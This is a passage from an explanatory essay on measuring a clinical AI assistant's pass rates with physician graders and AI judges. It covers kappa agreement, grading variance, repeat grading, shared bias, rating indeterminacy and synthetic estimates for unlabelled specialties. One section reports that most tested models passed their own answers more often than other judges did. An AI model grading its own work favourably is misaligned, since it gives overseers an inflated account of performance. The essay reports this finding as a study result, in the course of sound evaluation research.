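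The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3 per cent of its variation.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians grade five models' answers to the same 200 exam-style questions. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1 per cent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.612. The physicians could see a reference answer, which probably raised their agreement. Nine AI judges graded the same answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority, while a typical physician had 0.709 with the majority of the other nine physicians.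 The other eight AI judges ranged from 0.327 to 0.616.

Agreement also depends on what the graders assess. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and a judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. It adds that even high agreement does not show that the judge and the experts rate the same thing.

### The variance that graders add

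People asked the same survey question twice often give different answers. Kawano and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between graders the way survey statisticians treat this inconsistency, and cite a 1961 paper by Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad. *Simple Response Variance* (Biemer, 2004) reviews a 1964 version of the 1961 model for yes-or-no answers, which treats each response as a coin toss with its own probability of "yes".

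For grading, let $p_j$ be the share of qualified physicians who would pass answer $j$. The domain's true pass rate is then the average of $p_j$ over all its answers. Suppose $n$ randomly chosen answers get $m$ grades each, and $k$ physicians share the grading equally. The variance of the average grade is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nm}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{k}.$$

The sampling part, $\sigma_s^2$, measures how much $p_j$ varies between answers. The random grading part, $\sigma_r^2$, measures disagreement about individual answers. $\sigma_g^2$ measures how much physicians differ in overall leniency, which affects every answer a physician grades.

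HealthBench gives plausible values if each criterion applied to a response counts as one answer. If a physician passes answer $j$ with probability $p_j$, two physicians disagree on it with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$, so half the disagreement rate estimates the variance from grading. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 22 per cent of physician pairs disagreed, which gives a grading variance of 0.11. Differences in leniency account for about 0.004 of that and random disagreement for 0.106. At HealthBench's pass rate of 77 per cent, a single grade has a total variance of 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. That leaves 0.067 for real differences between answers, so more than 60 per cent of the variance comes from grading. Biemer shows that one minus kappa estimates this percentage, which is about 39 per cent for the German questions.

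If a different physician grades each answer, the usual standard error already includes all three parts, because they add up to 0.177. When one physician grades many answers, the usual standard error is too small. The table shows the actual standard error with the HealthBench values and one grade per answer.

| Physicians sharing the work | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.147 | 0.078 |
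| Five | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| One per answer | 0.133 | 0.042 |

The number of physicians has little effect on the error with ten answers, but with 100, relying on a single physician nearly doubles it. Those 100 labels are then only as informative as about 29 independent ones.

Leniency is a bigger problem when the hospital compares specialties. Physicians' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.066 in HealthBench, slightly more than the 0.06 by which the hospital's specialties typically differ from their predictions. If one cardiologist grades all the cardiology answers and one geneticist grades all the rare disease answers, a smoothing model will treat differences in their leniency as differences between the domains. The hospital can reduce this error by having several physicians grade each specialty and, where their training allows, having each physician grade more than one specialty. Leniency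 may also vary more than it did in HealthBench when physicians have no written criteria to follow.

### A second grade or a new answer

If a second grade costs as much as a grade on a new answer, grading a new answer is better because it reduces both sampling error and grading error. With the HealthBench values and a different physician for each grade, the standard error is 0.094 for twenty answers graded once and 0.110 for ten answers graded twice.

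The result can change when the output itself is expensive. Let $c$ be the cost of obtaining one output, measured in grades, and let $\sigma_r^2$ now include leniency. A budget of $B$ grades then pays for $B/(c+m)$ outputs with $m$ grades each, and the variance is

$$\frac{(c+m)\left(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2/m\right)}{B}.$$

Comparing $m=1$ with $m=2$ shows that two grades per output are better when

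$$c>\frac{2\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_r^2}.$$

This threshold is about 1.2 for HealthBench and about 3.2 for the German questions. Suppose an agent's attempt at replicating a research paper costs as much as two grades. A budget of 60 grades buys either 20 attempts graded once, with a standard error of 0.094, or 15 attempts graded twice, with a slightly lower standard error of 0.090. Last month's conversations with an assistant cost nothing to obtain, so the hospital should grade ungraded conversations rather than grade the same ones twice.

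A second grade is also useful when there are no ungraded answers left. In the trial planned earlier, physicians would grade all 60 sampled answers in each specialty once. If they disagreed as much as the physicians in HealthBench did, each specialty's "exact" pass rate would still have a typical error of about 0.04. A second round of grading would reduce it to 0.03.

An AI judge makes repeat grades more useful relative to grades on new answers. At best, it can predict every $p_j$ perfectly, which removes the sampling part of the variance, but it can't predict how a particular physician will grade a borderline answer. The remaining variance is then $\sigma_r^2/(nm)$, so a second grade on the same answer is as useful as a grade on a new one. This variance also limits how many labels any judge can save. A label used with a judge is worth at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ labels without one, where $\kappa$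 is the kappa between physicians. That limit is about 1.6 for HealthBench and 2.6 for the German questions.

Every evaluator needs some repeat grades, because single grades can't show how much the graders disagree. If two physicians grade each of 40 answers and differ on eight, the estimated grading variance is half the disagreement rate, or 0.10. The second physician should not see the first one's grade. Biemer notes that errors in repeated measurements tend to be positively correlated, which makes the variance estimate too low.

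### Errors that every grader shares

More grades don't reduce a bias that all the graders share. If every physician relies on the same outdated guideline and the pass rate comes out 0.05 too high, the squared bias is 0.0025 however many labels there are. With the HealthBench values, the variance of the estimated pass rate falls to that size at about 70 independent labels, and beyond that most of the error is bias. Repeat grading won't reveal the bias, because the physicians agree on the answers they all misgrade.

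An AI judge is a single grader that marks every output, so its leniency never averages out. In the tests by Philipp and colleagues, four of five models passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers 4 points less often.

Physicians could also decline to grade an answer. They typically declined 2.7 per cent of grades on the easiest questions and 13.7 per cent on the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never declined. If the hospital drops the missing grades, its labels will under-represent hard questions, so even a random sample will be biased.

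### When more than one grade is reasonable

Some disagreement arises because the instructions allow more than one grade. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one grade, from a response set, where the rater picks every grade that seems reasonable. They describe the forced choices on an item as

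$$O=F\,E\,\theta^*.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the distribution of response sets raters would give if they were always careful, $E$ describes their lapses of attention, and $F$ describes how they pick one grade from a set.

Suppose half of physicians consider an answer a clear pass, 20 per cent consider it a clear fail, and 30 per cent think either grade is defensible. If physicians in that last group pass it a third of the time, 60 per cent of all physicians will pass it. A judge could give the same response sets in the same proportions but pass the answer whenever both grades were defensible. It would then pass the answer 80 per cent of the time and look too lenient, even though it agreed with the physicians about which grades were defensible. Forced choices alone can't show how many physicians were in doubt, because the pass rate would also be 60 per cent if 60 per cent considered the answer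 a clear pass and 40 per cent a clear fail.

This affects which judge an evaluator chooses. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that the usual validation methods selected performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected after allowing for doubtful cases. A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports losses of up to 31 per cent. Both figures are maximums, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

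Guerdan and colleagues argue that the problem also undermines prediction-powered inference, which treats human ratings as the truth. In the example, the corrected estimate would still remove the gap between 80 and 60 per cent, because it converges to the average of the physicians' own choices. But it would not show that 30 per cent of the physicians could have chosen either rating. The hospital could ask for response sets on the answers that physicians are already labelling and report a range, here 50 to 80 per cent.

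Taking a majority vote changes what the hospital is measuring, so it doesn't solve the problem. If every physician has a 60 per cent chance of passing each answer in a domain, the pass rate is 60 per cent with single grades, 65 per cent with majorities of three, and nearly 100 per cent with majorities of a very large panel. An evaluator who compares domains should therefore use the same number of graders in each. To save labels, she can ask for a third grade only where the first two differ, since this gives the same majorities as three grades on every answer.

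### Asking a model what a group thinks

An evaluator who wants to know what share of physicians would pass an answer can ask a model to estimate that share directly. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested this approach on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each group, such as women or men, had said whether they personally found a comment toxic, and the study treated the average of their answers as the truth. Models then estimated what percentage of the group would find the comment toxic, without seeing any of the ratings.

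A single GPT model estimate of women's view as a group was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. One woman's rating is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the group's view, so an estimate from a model with a small bias can be more accurate.

This advantage applies to single comments and may disappear in a domain average. When different people rate 100 comments, their errors largely cancel, but the model's errors cancel only if they go in different directions on different comments. Averaging repeated estimates from the same model helped little because the estimates hardly varied.

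On DICES, a dataset of conversation safety ratings, the model's error grew as the group became narrower and was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Amin and colleagues did not test expert judgments. A hospital could ask its AI judge what share of physicians would pass each answer, but it would still need physicians' labels to correct its estimates.

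### A domain with no labels

Suppose the hospital starts using its assistant in dermatology. The judge has graded 400 answers, but no dermatologist has had time to label any. There is no direct estimate to correct or smooth, so the only option is a synthetic estimate based on the other specialties. Its model MSE is

$$\sigma^2+\text{Var}(x^\top\hat\beta),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is again the between-domain variance. With thirty specialties that have ten labels each, the two terms are about 0.0036 and 0.0018, so the typical error is 0.07. That is less than half the error of a corrected estimate based on ten labels, which makes the synthetic estimate look surprisingly good.

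The figure of 0.07 assumes that dermatology differs from its prediction about as much as the other specialties do from theirs, and that the judge's average means the same thing there as elsewhere. The second assumption could fail because many dermatology questions come with photographs, and if the judge can't assess those properly, its average may be far too high. The judge's grades can show that it scores dermatology answers differently from others, but only dermatology labels can show whether those scores are right.

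Even a few labels can reveal a wrong prediction. Suppose the regression predicts a pass rate of 0.78, but the pass rate from dermatologists would be only 0.52. A 95 per cent Wilson interval would exclude the prediction about 57 per cent of the time with ten random labels and about 85 per cent of the time with thirty. Thirty labels would take a dermatologist two and a half hours.

Without such labels, the evaluator can test the regression on the specialties that have them. She leaves out one specialty at a time, predicts its pass rate from the others and compares the prediction with the direct estimate. This test was misleading for choosing a smoothing method, but it suits a synthetic estimate, which has to predict the pass rate of a domain without any labels.

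She must subtract the sampling variance of the direct estimates from the squared gaps. With ten labels per specialty, the result is very noisy, like the debiased score, and could hardly distinguish a nearly perfect regression from one that is typically off by 0.14. With 100 labels per specialty, its standard error would fall from about 0.007 to about 0.002.

More labels from the tested specialties won't make dermatology similar to them. Domains often lack labels because they are new or rare, or because few experts are available, and any of these may also affect how well the assistant performs. Leaving out a single surgical specialty is an easy test if the other surgical specialties stay in. Leaving out a whole branch of the taxonomy is a harder test and closer to predicting a domain unlike any of the labeled ones, but it still shows only how well the regression predicts branches that already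 have labels.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic estimates can work. The models of child poverty did well overall, even though most US counties had no household in the survey. However, one version overestimated poverty in college towns. In the PRISM ratings, a straight line based on the judge's averages alone would explain about 86 per cent of the differences between domains. But those 63 domains pair each of 21 chatbots with each of three types of conversation, so PRISM does not show how well the line would predict a fourth type.

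Kawano and colleagues note that their smoothing models can produce an estimate for any unlabelled domain whose covariates are known, but they consider it an open question when these estimates are reliable. The hospital should therefore label the dermatology figure as a prediction and not rank it alongside specialties that physicians have checked.

### When experts can't tell whether an answer is right

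Physicians' grades are correct by definition if the hospital wants to know which answers physicians would approve. As measurements of which answers are medically right, the grades can contain errors and may be less accurate than the AI judge's.

Biemer gives the bias that wrong grades cause. Let $\pi$ be the true share of right answers, $u$ the share of right answers that physicians wrongly fail, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that they wrongly pass. The average grade is then off by

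$$-u\pi+w(1-\pi).$$

Suppose 60 per cent of the rare-disease answers are right. Physicians fail 5 per cent of the right answers but pass 40 per cent of the wrong ones because the mistakes are subtle, so they pass 73 per cent overall. The judge also fails 5 per cent of the right answers but passes only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so it passes 61 per cent overall, which is close to the true figure. As physicians labelled more answers, the corrected estimate would move from 61 towards 73 per cent and its interval would narrow around the wrong value, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that its judge was too strict.

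This becomes more likely as AI systems outperform experts. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer the tasks in HealthBench Professional, a test built on clinicians' work. The physicians worked in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access, but a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored higher. This does not prove that the physicians would grade worse than a model, since answering and grading are different tasks. But graders will sometimes mark correct answers wrong when the system is more accurate than they are.

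Latent class analysis can sometimes estimate two graders' error rates without knowing the right grades, by treating the right grade as an unobserved variable. When a physician and an AI judge both grade a set of answers as right or wrong, the four possible combinations of grades give three independent proportions. These are too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the true share of right answers and two error rates for each grader. In 1980 Hui and Walter proposed splitting the data into two groups with different true shares. If each grader's error rates are the same in both groups, there are six independent proportions and six unknowns.

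The method also assumes that, among items with the same correct grade, the physician's errors are unrelated to the judge's. This is doubtful if the judge learned from the same textbooks and guidelines as the physician. The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful, because judges' error rates can differ considerably between domains and systems.

Biopsy results and later diagnoses are better standards where they exist, because they don't depend on a grader's opinion. If the hospital had them for a random sample of answers, it could use them to correct the judge. But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they are worried about, so the answers the hospital can check this way are not a random sample.
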